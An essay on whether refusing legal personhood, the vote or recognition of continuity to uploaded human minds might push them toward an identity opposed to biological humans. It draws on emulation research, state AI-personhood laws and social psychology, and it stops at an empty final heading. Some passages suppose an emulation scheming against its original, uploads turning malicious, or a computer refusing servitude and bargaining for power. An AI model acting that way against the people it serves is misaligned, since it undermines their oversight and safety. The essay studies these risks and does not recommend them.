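# Would refusing personhood to uploaded minds push them toward a separate identity?

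## Uploads, the three refusals and why their loyalty matters

An upload is a person's mind running on a computer, as a detailed model built from a scan of that person's brain. The process is called whole brain emulation or, more loosely, mind uploading. No upload exists, but philosophers and AI researchers discuss the prospect, partly for safety reasons. An upload would start out with a human being's values, which nobody knows how to guarantee in an AI designed from scratch. Whether uploads would go on applying those values to biological humans (people living in the bodies they were born with) may depend on how biological humans treat them. Refusing uploads legal standing, the vote, or acknowledgement as the people they were before the scan might lead them to see themselves as a separate group, opposed to biological humans. Since there are no uploads to study, the evidence has to come from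 human minorities who faced comparable refusals.

### From scan to running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how a brain would be emulated. While the brain is alive, researchers record its neurons firing, using fluorescent indicators under a microscope or implanted electrodes, and sometimes switch particular neurons on or off to see what changes. After death, technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image every section, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and people correct its mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To turn the map into a running program, modellers choose equations for neurons and synapses, tune the parameters until the model's activity matches the recordings,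 and attach a robotic or virtual body so that the model can sense and move.

They count the result as an emulation only if it behaves as the brain did for the same internal reasons, whereas a simulation merely matches the outputs. They give the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary, which could reproduce the diarist's style and opinions but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative is therefore not an upload, however good the likeness.

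Mapping of this kind destroys the brain, so with anything like present techniques a person would have to die before becoming an upload, and the upload would be the only candidate for being that person. A non-destructive scanner would leave the original person alive, and both the person and the upload could claim the same name and house. No such scanner exists. Functional MRI and EEG can monitor a whole living brain, but neither can resolve single neurons.

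Copying raises a different difficulty because it requires only the upload's file. Kent (2019) argues in *Replication Ethics* that scanning a brain would very plausibly take far more resources than duplicating the resulting software, so making a thousand uploads of one person would take fewer resources than making one upload each of a thousand people. A large population of uploads might then descend from a handful of originals. Every copy would start with whatever loyalty or grievance the upload had acquired by the time it was copied.

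### Where brain emulation stands

A human upload is a long way off. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to the synapse is about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of the whole, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully checked neurons among its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain at ten-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, largely because AI now does most of the tracing. Even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace than those of a larval fish.

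Recording neurons is further behind than mapping them. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-cell resolution. The closest recordings cover about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings in large brains to stay sparse for the foreseeable future, so anyone emulating a human brain will have to infer much of what its neurons do from how they connect. No reliable method for this exists yet. The difficulty is clear in the worm, whose wiring diagram has existed since 1986. Models based on the diagram reproduce some of the worm's behaviour, but Davy Deng, a doctoral student quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, says that scientists have still not managed to emulate its brain activity.

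The most publicised result of 2026 came in March, when the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom and then ate. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team connected an existing model of the fly brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons and 50 million connections, to an existing model of the fly body, and the two exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds. A handful of the brain's output neurons steered the body, compared with more than a thousand in a real fly, and the engineers set the strength of each one's effect by hand. Controllers already trained to imitate a fly's gait produced the walking. The simulated visual system had little effect on behaviour, and learning, hunger and hormones were largely missing.

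Within weeks, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington had connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and successfully trained the combination to walk, which showed how little a walking fly proves. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* also quotes Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, conceding that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy". Another critique, *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*, questions how the brain could be controlling the body when the model seemed to have no spinal cord. The anatomical data needed to add one now exists. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes how a collaboration between Google and the Janelia Research Campus published the complete wiring of a male fly's central nervous system, including the nerve cord, in September 2026. With over 166,000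 neurons and 125 million connections, it is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

Researchers can simulate far more of a mouse brain than they have mapped. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The largest densely mapped piece of real mouse brain holds about 120,000 neurons, so the simulation cannot have been a copy of any particular mouse. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that running such a model does not make it "complete or accurate". The McGovern Institute cites an estimate that a full map of the mouse brain may take another 10 to 15 years, though faster AI tracing could shorten that.

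### Why their loyalty matters

The developers of an AI system cannot write human values into it directly. They reward some outputs and discourage others, and the system may end up pursuing something they didn't intend. An upload would not need this training to acquire human values. If the emulation is accurate enough, as *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) assumes, she begins with the scanned person's memories, personality and values, and presumably with her fondness for particular people. The essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* offers uploading as an existence proof that a greater intelligence can have aims that almost perfectly match those of a lesser one. Somebody could scan her own brain and run the copy at many times the speed of human thought, without anyone having to define human values.

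The same essay includes an exception. The emulation might scheme against the original if, for instance, the original forced it to work constantly. This could happen even if the scan was accurate and the emulation's values had not changed since, because the cause would be how it was treated.

Feygin and colleagues worry about betrayal too. They expect an upload to become far more intelligent than its makers and think it could well turn malicious, so they propose choosing the first person carefully. They want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who dislikes conflict, forms strong bonds, cares about the welfare of all people and has little appetite for power. This seems sensible, but selection determines only what the upload is like at the start, and they also assume that her experiences will continue to shape her. A warm person with strong bonds may be especially hurt when her government declares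 her or her friends to be software.

Ordinary human values have not stopped human groups from going to war with each other, because people care more about those they count as their own. The argument that uploads are the safer kind of digital mind therefore depends on uploads continuing to count biological humans as their own, though its proponents seldom say so. The argument has other weak points, such as the risk that a flawed scan distorts a personality or that an upload edits herself, but those are engineering problems. Whether uploads keep counting biological humans as their own depends partly on how the law and other people treat them.

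### The three refusals

Biological humans could deny uploads legal personhood, the vote and recognition of continuity. Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law, which allows someone to own property, make contracts and sue. Recognition of continuity means treating an upload, in law or in daily life, as the same person whose brain was scanned.

Joan, an invented example, is a retired surveyor with a husband, a house and a pension. At 71 she has herself destructively scanned, and the upload remembers the consent form when it wakes up.

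In one country, the law makes uploads legal persons but doesn't let them vote. Joan can therefore own shares, rent server space and sue her hosting company, but she can't vote in the next election. Companies and most resident foreigners are already legal persons without a vote.

In another country, Joan is a legal person and can vote, but the law treats her as a new person. The registrar has issued a death certificate for the surveyor whose life she remembers. The surveyor's house has passed to her children under the will, her pension has stopped, and her husband is a widower who may remarry. Joan can open a bank account, but the savings she remembers putting away belong to the surveyor's estate. Some philosophers would agree with the registrar. Wang (2026) argues that even if an upload were conscious, its consciousness would belong to "it" and no longer to "me".

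A third possibility is that her family never doubts she is the same person, but the law classes her as a program that her hosting company owns. Her children call her every Sunday and ask where she put the spare keys. If the company switches her off, she has no legal claim against it.

The refusals are not fully independent. A country that denies uploads personhood will nearly always deny them the vote too. Legal continuity also depends on personhood, because property and marriages cannot carry over to an entity that cannot legally own property or be married. Continuity is harder still to settle when the original survives or there are several copies. If Joan's body had survived the scan, the biological Joan would presumably keep the house, and if the company ran five copies of her, even a sympathetic court would have to decide what to do with one pension. A country might therefore recognise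 continuity for an only upload but refuse it to copies, without any ill will towards them.

### Belonging, distance and opposition

Social psychologists have terms for what might happen to Joan's loyalties, most of them from social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed at the University of Bristol in the 1970s. They started from the idea that people draw part of their sense of who they are from the groups they belong to. An ingroup is any group that a person thinks of as "we", and an outgroup is one she thinks of as "they". Group identification is how much she sees a group as part of who she is and feels attached to it, which can vary widely between members of the same group.

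In his best-known experiments, Tajfel sorted schoolboys into groups on a trivial pretext, such as whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. He then had each boy divide small sums of money between other boys, identified only by a number and a group. Even so, the boys favoured their own group, and often accepted less for it if that left the other group further behind. Uploads and biological humans would differ far more obviously than these groups did, so some favouritism on both sides is likely even where the law treats everyone alike. The refusals could add to it, since on the rejection-identification model, lasting rejection by a dominant group makes members of a minority identify more with the minority.

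People also belong to several groups at once, some of which contain others. A Glaswegian can be both a Scot and a European, and Joan could be both an upload and a human being. So she could change in three different ways, and evidence of one change is not evidence of the others.

The mildest is attachment to other uploads. Joan would agree on a survey that being an upload is an important part of who she is. She spends her evenings with other uploads and gives money to their legal fund, but she still says "we" when she talks about the human race.

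Disidentification from humanity goes further than rarely thinking about it. The upload actively distances herself, correcting people who call her human and regarding humanity's troubles as somebody else's business. She might do this without growing closer to other uploads, and end up attached to neither group.

Psychologists would call opposition to biological humans an oppositional identity, which people define partly by rejecting or resisting the dominant group. Joan would now count a loss for biological humans as a gain for uploads, or turn against a custom because biological humans follow it. Campaigning for the vote would not by itself show such an identity, since people can protest against a government because they want to be included.

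The safety argument still holds if an upload grows attached to other uploads, because she can love her own kind and still wish the rest well. Disidentification weakens it, since her benevolence may no longer extend to biological humans when their interests conflict with hers. Opposition would give her a motive to harm them. A study that finds only that rejected people grow more attached to their own minority therefore hasn't shown a dangerous effect.

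## How existing law and public opinion would treat uploads

No legislature has passed a law about uploads, but several US states have passed laws about artificial intelligence that would probably apply to them. Whether Joan counted as a person in those states would depend on definitions that legislators wrote with chatbots in mind.

### State laws against AI personhood

Idaho acted first, in 2022, with a statute titled *Personhood Status*, under which "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". The statute defines none of these terms. Joan could argue that her intelligence isn't artificial, since nobody designed the way she thinks. She could also argue that she has been a person for 71 years and isn't asking Idaho to grant her anything, but this works only if the court already accepts that she and the surveyor are the same woman. The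 state could reply that she is a file on a server, and therefore an inanimate object.

Utah's law is harder to get round. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) forbids courts, legislators and rule-making agencies to grant or "recognize" personhood in AI, so Joan's past as a person wouldn't help her. The same ban covers inanimate objects, the weather and eight other categories. The chapter defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*, but only to exclude other organisms, and companies remain legal persons. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) quotes a broader description from the bill's sponsor, Walt Brooks: "It identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it." Judges who followed Brooks would have to decide whether an upload, which has no cells or DNA, can belong to a biological species. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah also have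 statutes suggesting that embryos are people, and that both states justify this by genetics. An upload would not meet that standard because it has no DNA.

Tennessee's law makes it hardest for Joan to count as a person. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), the House passed it by 93 votes to 2 and it became law in April 2026. It excludes from the word "person" any AI, "a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine". That covers Joan, who is a software program running on computer hardware, whatever else she may be. In 2023, the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* removed AI and inanimate objects from that state's definition of "person". Liebman notes that the legislature had dropped an outright ban from the bill. The remaining text is a general rule for reading other statutes, and a later statute could include uploads simply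 by naming them.

Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would deny AI personhood and declare it "nonsentient" for all legal purposes. The bill defines AI as "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" and producing outputs by computation. A judge would probably apply that definition to Joan, even though neuroscientists may distinguish emulating a brain from simulating one. She could not own property, marry or sit on a company's board, and anything she earned would belong to whoever was responsible for running her. Nor could anyone sue her, because liability for harm would fall on her owner or user, or in some cases on her developer. The Highland County Press reported that TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, objects that the definition is too broad. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026, and Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely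 won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that no AI regulation was likely to pass before the legislature's December deadline.

At least nine states had passed or introduced such measures by June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Many will fail, as a Missouri bill with a definition close to Ohio's did in 2026. An Oklahoma bill passed the House 94 to 2 but was still waiting for a Senate vote in late April. The idea is popular nonetheless, and no longer only among conservatives, who sponsored the Idaho and Utah laws. According to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026), a Democratic legislator in Kentucky announced a similar bill in September.

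Some of the sponsors' reasons apply to uploads better than others. Most sponsors want to stop companies from blaming accidents on their software, which is a poor reason to deny Joan personhood, since she could be sued and punished herself if the law allowed it. The Tennessee sponsors also cited chatbots on election ballots and robots appointed as chief executives, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Other reasons are religious. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Ohio's sponsor answered "imago dei", meaning that humans bear God's image. It is unclear whether he thinks that image would survive a scan. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), that state's sponsor argues that "machines are created by man"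 and must never be raised to the status of people. That argument is harder to apply to Joan, who was born to human parents before she was uploaded.

Legislators might therefore exempt uploads once some of their voters' parents had become uploads. But they would need a majority to pass an exemption, and the exclusion is already in force in four states. None of the nine measures has a sunset clause, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it. A court could still strike one down. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it intrudes on the judiciary's powers. All this evidence comes from a few American states, and other countries may decide differently. But where such laws exist, an upload would begin without personhood and have to win it.

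### Arguments for making uploads persons

Legal theory poses few obstacles to personhood for uploads, and neither the orthodox theory nor the bundle theory requires a person to have a body. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or duties, and ships and cities already qualify. The rival bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of separate entitlements and burdens, such as basic legal protections and liability for harm. Under this theory, a legislature could give uploads some of these and withhold the rest.

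Corporations are the usual precedent for nonhuman persons, but a weaker one than they seem, because American courts have mostly extended constitutional rights to them on the grounds that their shareholders already had those rights. A chatbot has no comparable group of people whose rights it could claim. An upload could claim the rights of the person who was scanned, though this again assumes that a court will connect the two.

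Hubbard's *Do Androids Dream?* (2011) proposes a test for personhood that doesn't depend on how an entity came to exist. He imagines a university's computer system announcing that it refuses to be a slave and offering 70 percent of its capacity in exchange for power and upkeep. He would accept its claim to be a person if it could interact with its surroundings and engage in complex thought and communication. It would also need a sense of self, with a plan for its life that it cares about achieving, and the ability to live in a community with others, if only out of mutual self-interest. Hubbard argues that anything that passes should own itself unless there is a very good reason to refuse.

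An accurate upload of a healthy adult would pass Hubbard's test almost automatically, because the original would have passed it. It might be difficult to prove that the upload is accurate, since a good imitation could give the same answers in court, but the test depends only on what the entity can do. Self-ownership would protect the upload from being sold or forced to work. It would not give the upload the right to vote, because Hubbard sets aside wider civil and political rights. He also discusses whether to restrict artificial persons so that they don't replace humans as the dominant species, a worry that applies to uploads who can multiply.

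Few lawyers have written about uploads specifically. Muzyka (2014), in *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities*, names emulated humans as a group separate from AI whose personhood the law should also consider. The state laws don't distinguish between the two.

Uploads could also be worse off even without a law against AI personhood. *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, by João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin in JURIST, illustrates this with the television comedy *Upload*. A company called Horizen scans dying people and runs them in a virtual resort, where they can't earn money and the company owns whatever they create. They agreed to this in the terms of service, which the hero accepted while lying on a hospital trolley. Marinotti and Lubin argue that existing law could produce much the same result. The US Copyright Office registers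 only works by human beings, and a Chinese court has given the rights in an AI's articles to the company behind it. Under California law, a take-it-or-leave-it contract stands unless its terms are unreasonably harsh, and a court that does not regard uploads as persons may not regard their treatment as harsh. The human rights activists in the series campaign for everyone's right to be uploaded but largely ignore what happens to people afterwards.

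### Copying and the vote

A government that accepted uploads as persons would still have a serious reason to keep them from voting. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by carrying Florida by 537 votes. If an upload copied herself, and every version of her then made one copy in each later round, there would be 1,024 of her after ten rounds. If each had a vote, a party could win a close election by renting servers to run more copies of its supporters. This would not require fraud or delusion, because the copies would agree with each other, having been one person the week before.

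The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-author Carl Shulman have raised the problem that digital minds of any kind could multiply their votes by copying themselves. One person, one vote works among biological humans because making a new voter takes two parents and about 18 years, and the child may well vote differently from them. If copying were easy, a society would have to restrict either the copying or the votes.

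Several restrictions would be milder than denying uploads the vote. The government could license copying, but this would work only if it could detect unlicensed copies, which might be hard when a copy could be just a file on a private server. It could also apply the voting age to copies, so that each had to wait 18 years to vote. This would stop a party from making copies to win the next election, but not from making them to win one 18 years later.

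A more direct solution is to give every scanned person a single vote for all their uploads to share. Five uploads of Joan would have a fifth of a vote each, and making a sixth would not give them more voting power overall. This would be fair at first but become less so as the uploads took different jobs and came to disagree about politics. A hosting company could also dilute Joan's vote by copying her without asking. And the system requires an official record of which upload came from which person, so a country that refused to connect uploads to their originals could not use it.

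Alternatively, uploads could elect a fixed number of representatives of their own. Copies could then never outvote biological humans, but the constitution would divide voters into uploads and everyone else.

The copying objection justifies limits on copies, but not taking the vote from a woman who has never been copied and who voted in every election before her scan. Her independence is a separate worry, since whoever runs the server could threaten to switch her off or might read her choice from her memory. Secure hosting could reduce these risks, and most democracies let people vote even if they live in care homes and depend on others for everything.

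Even so, denying uploads the vote seems the most likely of the three refusals to last. The reason is easy to explain and appeals even to people who have nothing against uploads. In the United States, the refusal might not require a new law. The Constitution grants citizenship to persons "born or naturalized" there, so a court that treated Joan as a new person might find that she was never born and is therefore not a citizen by birth.

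### Death before uploading

The existing law of death would deny recognition of continuity without any new legislation. Most US states follow a model statute under which people are dead when their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or when the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. Cutting a brain into thin sections meets both conditions. The statute refers to the brain in Joan's skull, so it would not help her to object that her brain's functions did not stop irreversibly because they are running again on a computer.

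People would probably be declared legally dead before they were scanned. Those who want to be uploaded can already pay for biostasis, the long-term preservation of a body or brain in the hope of revival. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) note in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* that the best preservation would begin before legal death. But in every jurisdiction they know of, staff must wait until a doctor has pronounced death, and anyone who began earlier would risk a homicide charge. If the scan followed decades later, the person's estate would have been divided long before the upload woke.

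Joan would lose her house, pension and marriage automatically, without any court considering whether the upload was the same person. When a missing person whom a court has declared dead turns up alive, the court can revoke the declaration, although the property may be gone and a spouse's new marriage often stands. Joan couldn't rely on this, because revocation corrects mistaken declarations, and the body she left behind would show that hers was correct.

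A woman planning to upload could prepare to some extent. Americans can already leave money in trust for a pet, and a court might allow something similar for an upload, with a trustee paying the hosting fees. This would keep her running without making her the owner of anything. If uploading ended her marriage, she and her husband could not remarry, at least under Ohio's bill, which would void any marriage between a human and an AI system.

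Joan's children could call the upload Mum without any official's approval. But a government would have to act to restore Joan's legal identity, and it would need some reason to think that the upload really is Joan.

### Whether the upload is the same person

Philosophers have argued for centuries about what makes someone the same person over time, and their disagreements carry over to uploading. One tradition follows John Locke, who defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. His successors hold that people survive as long as their memories, intentions and character continue in the right way. Many of them would consider an upload of Joan to be Joan, since she remembers Joan's wedding and still means to fix the gate. Others in the same tradition think this continuity must have its normal cause, a living brain, and doubt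 that a scan and a computer are an adequate substitute.

Animalists, such as the philosopher Eric Olson, think that a person is a living organism. On this view, Joan was a human animal that died, and the upload is something else that mistakenly believes it was once a child. Some philosophers take a middle position in which the brain matters more than the rest of the body. They might accept that a woman is still the same person if surgeons replace her neurons one at a time with artificial ones while she stays awake and talking, but not if a technician slices up her brain and models it afterwards.

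People who believe in souls face the different question of whether the soul would follow the data, which a scan could not answer. Two uploads of the same person would make the question even harder, since most believers think a person has only one soul.

Copies are also a problem for Locke's successors. If two uploads both remember Joan's life, they can't both be Joan, because they are not each other. Robert Nozick argued that a person continues as whichever later candidate is closest to them, provided that no other is equally close. A single upload might then be Joan, but if a second were made, neither would be, even though nothing about the first had changed. Derek Parfit thought this showed that people are wrong to worry about identity. He held that what matters in survival is that one's memories and character carry on, which they can do in two uploads at once. On his view, Joan has no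 reason to fear being scanned, whether or not the registrar records the upload as her.

Judges could treat the upload as Joan for her pension and as a new person for her marriage, without resolving any of this. The law already does something similar with adopted children, who belong to their adoptive family for most purposes but to their birth family for the rules on incest. But no current argument is strong enough to force a reluctant government to recognise her, and both sides can cite respectable philosophers.

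### What people think about uploading

Even people who work in biostasis, who might be expected to have the fewest doubts, disagree about whether whole brain emulation would count as revival. McKenzie and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 46 of them in 2025 and received 22 replies. Respondents thought emulation was the revival method most likely to be developed first. Their disagreement does not seem to be mainly about memory, since many expect the information in a preserved brain to survive but still doubt that the person would. When asked what would convince them that a preserved brain still held the information critical to identity and most long-term memories, 17 of the 21 who answered chose evidence that its connections could still be traced.

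A sample of 22 is tiny, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that practitioners are probably more optimistic than other scientists. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that preserve people or brains. That optimism and those affiliations make the doubts more telling. If specialists who have spent years trying to help people survive death can't agree that an upload has done so, a probate court is unlikely to be more easily convinced.

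The best-known experiments on public opinion come from the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues, who published four studies with a total of 952 participants in 2018. Participants read about a scientist who transfers his mind to a computer, and judged the morality of his action. Those more prone to sexual disgust or more concerned with purity condemned it more strongly, while those familiar with science fiction were more approving. The results suggest that some of the hostility to uploading is a gut reaction, which legal argument may not shift. However, participants judged the decision to upload, not how the upload should be treated afterwards, and someone who condemns the decision might still want the uploaded scientist to keep his property.

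The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, asked more directly about rights in its 2023 survey of US adults. It found that 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI, while 69 percent supported banning sentient AI. Some people evidently held both views, since one can oppose creating a being and still want to protect it once it exists. The survey also asked how much moral concern people felt for exact digital copies of human brains. That question comes closer to uploads, but people can feel moral concern for an entity, such as a dog, without wanting it to have the right to vote or inherit.

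None of these respondents had met an upload. Their answers probably reflect what they think of AI, death and science fiction, and could change with the wording of the question. For example, "a digital copy of a brain" sounds more like property than "your mother, after her scan" does. Such surveys are a poor guide to how people would treat uploads they knew. They are better evidence of public opinion before the first upload wakes, by which time legislators will already have written the definitions that apply to uploads.

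## What theories predict when a group is rejected

An upload might be denied legal personhood before she had met anyone who disliked her. Several theories in social psychology disagree about whether people shut out by a dominant group turn towards each other, turn away from that group or try harder to belong to it.

### The rejection-identification model

Branscombe, Schmitt and Harvey (1999), in *Perceiving Pervasive Discrimination Among African Americans*, proposed the rejection-identification model to explain how people cope with prejudice that they expect to last. The model starts from how people believe they are treated, which may differ from how others treat them. In the study's questionnaire, African American participants estimated how far racial prejudice would be to blame for ambiguous setbacks, such as a waiter taking everyone else's order first. According to the model, people who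 blame prejudice in many different situations have come to see it as a permanent part of their lives, and this belief affects their well-being, attachment to the minority and feelings about the majority.

Expecting prejudice everywhere harms a person's well-being, because she concludes that the people with most of the power have rejected her group and that she can do little about it. The evidence for this part of the model is good. *The consequences of perceived discrimination for psychological well-being* (2014) pooled 328 results from about 144,000 people and found a correlation of −0.23 between perceived discrimination and well-being. That accounts for only about 5 percent of the differences in well-being, and some of the correlation may arise because unhappy people are quicker to see prejudice. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning discrimination at random. *The Immediate Effect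 of Discrimination on Mental Health* (Emmer et al., 2024) combined 73 experimental studies and found that discrimination worsened mental health by 0.3 of a standard deviation, though these studies measured only immediate effects.

The same belief strengthens identification with the minority, which partly repairs the damage. A person who has given up on the majority invests in people who will accept her, and feels better for it. The total effect on well-being is therefore a sum:

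total effect = direct harm + (effect of perceived prejudice on identification × effect of identification on well-being)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the direct harm is −0.4 and the other two effects are +0.5 and +0.4. Multiplying those two gives a benefit from identification of +0.2, which offsets half the harm and leaves a total effect of −0.2. If the benefit were as large as the harm, a survey would find no correlation between perceived prejudice and well-being, even though both effects were present. Branscombe and colleagues therefore estimated the harm and the benefit separately, and in their data the benefit only partly offset the harm.

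Perceived prejudice also raises hostility to the dominant group. People resent treatment that they think is unfair, and if it comes from many members of a group in many settings, they blame the whole group. In the model, perceived prejudice causes this hostility directly, rather than through attachment to the minority, although hostility and attachment may rise together. A government worried about hostile uploads might try to stop them from meeting or organising. If the model is right, this would not reduce their resentment, and it would remove something that made the rejection easier to bear.

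### Why rejected people would turn to each other

The link between prejudice and identification relies on Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary's 1995 argument that people have a fundamental need to belong. Exclusion hurts even when little is at stake. In one study that Branscombe and colleagues cite, people who received the silent treatment reported lower self-esteem, less control and a weaker sense that their lives had meaning. They also argue that someone who cannot satisfy the need to belong in one group will look for another, and a minority facing the same exclusion is an obvious choice.

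Ellemers, Spears and Doosje (2002), in *Self and Social Identity*, doubt that the need to belong is so general. They think it arises only towards groups to which a person already feels committed. If Joan has a general need to belong, she may take to other uploads because they are available. But if her need is tied to particular groups, she will miss her family and perhaps her country, and uploads she doesn't know will be a poor substitute.

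The first uploads would also have no established community to join, whereas African Americans had churches, student unions and a long shared history. But people can form a group when they share little more than how others treat them. *Where Are You Really From?* (Cheryan and Monin, 2005) describes a study of international students in which those who perceived more discrimination identified more as international students, but no more with their home countries. Uploads might become a group in the same way, even if they had nothing else in common.

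### When the model should apply

Branscombe and colleagues expect only some slights to push people towards their own group. If one bigoted landlord turns a woman away, she can blame the landlord instead of herself and expect better from the next one. Jennifer Crocker and Brenda Major argued in 1989 that blaming prejudice protects self-esteem, and Branscombe and colleagues accept that it may do so after an isolated event. It no longer protects her once she expects the next landlord to be a bigot too. A rude bank clerk would therefore matter much less to Joan than a statute that every bank in the state must follow, although the statute might seem easier to escape if she could move her file to another state.

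The prejudice must also seem unfair. Branscombe and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attractive man rejected overweight women. The women attributed the rejection to their weight and felt worse than women of average weight, apparently because they considered weight a legitimate reason. Some uploads may react similarly. If Joan thought of uploads as software before she became one, she may partly agree with the law. Uploads might also consider a limit on copies' votes fair but resent a total ban on voting.

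The model also fits best where individuals cannot leave the minority. Ellemers reported in 1993 that members of low-status groups in the laboratory identified more with their group if they thought they could not move up on their own. The boundary around uploads looks closed, because a biological human can become an upload but an upload cannot go back. The legal boundary could still be open to individuals. If courts declared uploads to be persons one by one as they passed a test like Hubbard's, the more confident ones would have a reason to pursue their own cases and leave the rest behind.

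Ellemers and colleagues report that people identify more with their group when its status is unstable, which gives them a reason to compete for a better one. Unstable status can coexist with lasting prejudice. An upload might expect prejudice every day and still believe that uploads will win the vote within ten years. Ellemers and colleagues also report that people think of themselves more as individuals when they feel they don't belong in the group. An upload who is certain that she is Joan might regard the label "upload" as an official's mistake and never identify with it.

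These conditions are plausible, but researchers have not firmly established them. *Testing the basic socio structural assumptions of social identity theory*, a paper about women's leadership, calls the evidence on how such conditions affect people's choice of strategy scarce and mixed.

The model also applies only to disadvantaged groups. In *Perceiving Discrimination Against One's Gender Group has Different Implications for Well-Being*, Schmitt, Branscombe and colleagues surveyed undergraduates and found that women who perceived more discrimination against women identified more with other women. Among men, perceiving discrimination against men was unrelated to identifying with other men. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that men face discrimination in fewer settings and can more easily avoid it. It is unclear whether uploads would count as disadvantaged. An upload who has no rights and depends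 on a hosting company for electricity would, but one who thinks a hundred times faster than humans and controls a fortune through her lawyers may regard the law as an irritation and feel no need of other uploads.

### Leaving the larger group

The 1999 model doesn't cover how rejection affects a minority's tie to the larger group, such as the nation. Inga Jasinskaja-Lahti and her colleagues addressed this in 2009 with the rejection-disidentification model. They argue that immigrants' willingness to identify with a society depends on whether it accepts them. When the majority rejects immigrants, they distance themselves from the nation, which lowers their opinion of the majority. Their attachment to their own minority group need not change.

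On this account, hostility comes at least partly from losing a shared "we", rather than directly from perceived prejudice as in the rejection-identification model. An upload who still thought of herself as human, perhaps because her children rang every Sunday, might therefore keep her goodwill towards biological humans despite a hostile law.

Jasinskaja-Lahti, Mähönen and Ketokivi (2012), in *The dynamics of ethnic discrimination, identities, and outgroup attitudes*, followed Ingrian Finns, whose ancestors had left Finland for Russia between the 17th and early 20th centuries. Finland let them return because of their descent, and such migrants may well expect to count as Finns, but many Finns question whether they are Finnish. Those who met more discrimination than they had anticipated tended to become less attached to Finland and less fond of Finns. Joan's position would resemble theirs,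 because she too would be asking to rejoin a group she thought she belonged to. Her expectations could matter as much as the law. An upload whose consent form warned her that she would be legally dead might take the refusal better than one whose clinic had promised that she would keep her house.

The Ingrian Finns did not identify more strongly as Russians in response to discrimination. Jasinskaja-Lahti and colleagues suggest that the migrants either thought their low position was temporary and not worth reacting to, or thought it was permanent and saw no point in reacting. They find the second explanation more plausible, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that lasting prejudice strengthens minority identification. They also mention a related study in which migrants who considered their group's low status legitimate identified more as Russians, although the 1999 model predicts stronger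 identification only when prejudice seems illegitimate. If permanence can explain both a rise in identification and the absence of one, the theory needs a more precise account of how permanence affects identification before anyone can use it to predict how uploads would react.

The same pattern has appeared outside immigrant groups. In *Neither Asian nor American*, Nguyen, Wellman and Beam (2026) compared the two models among Asian Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic, including a sample born in the United States. Perceived discrimination was associated with a weaker American identity but not with a stronger Asian one.

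People who disidentify with a country may not fight back. Jasinskaja-Lahti, Celikkol and colleagues, in *When Psychological Contract Is Violated*, studied Russian speakers in three countries and concluded that disidentification can make minorities more hostile but also more passive. They may become more passive because people who no longer regard a country as theirs have less reason to campaign to change it. Uploads who disidentified would be unlikely to lead a revolt, but biological humans could not count on their help either.

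People can detach themselves from a group without being personally rejected by it. Becker and Tausch (2014) note that they may do so on moral grounds, for example when they decide that the group does not deserve its high status. An upload who had every right she wanted might still turn away from humanity after watching a company delete its other uploads.

### When identification comes first

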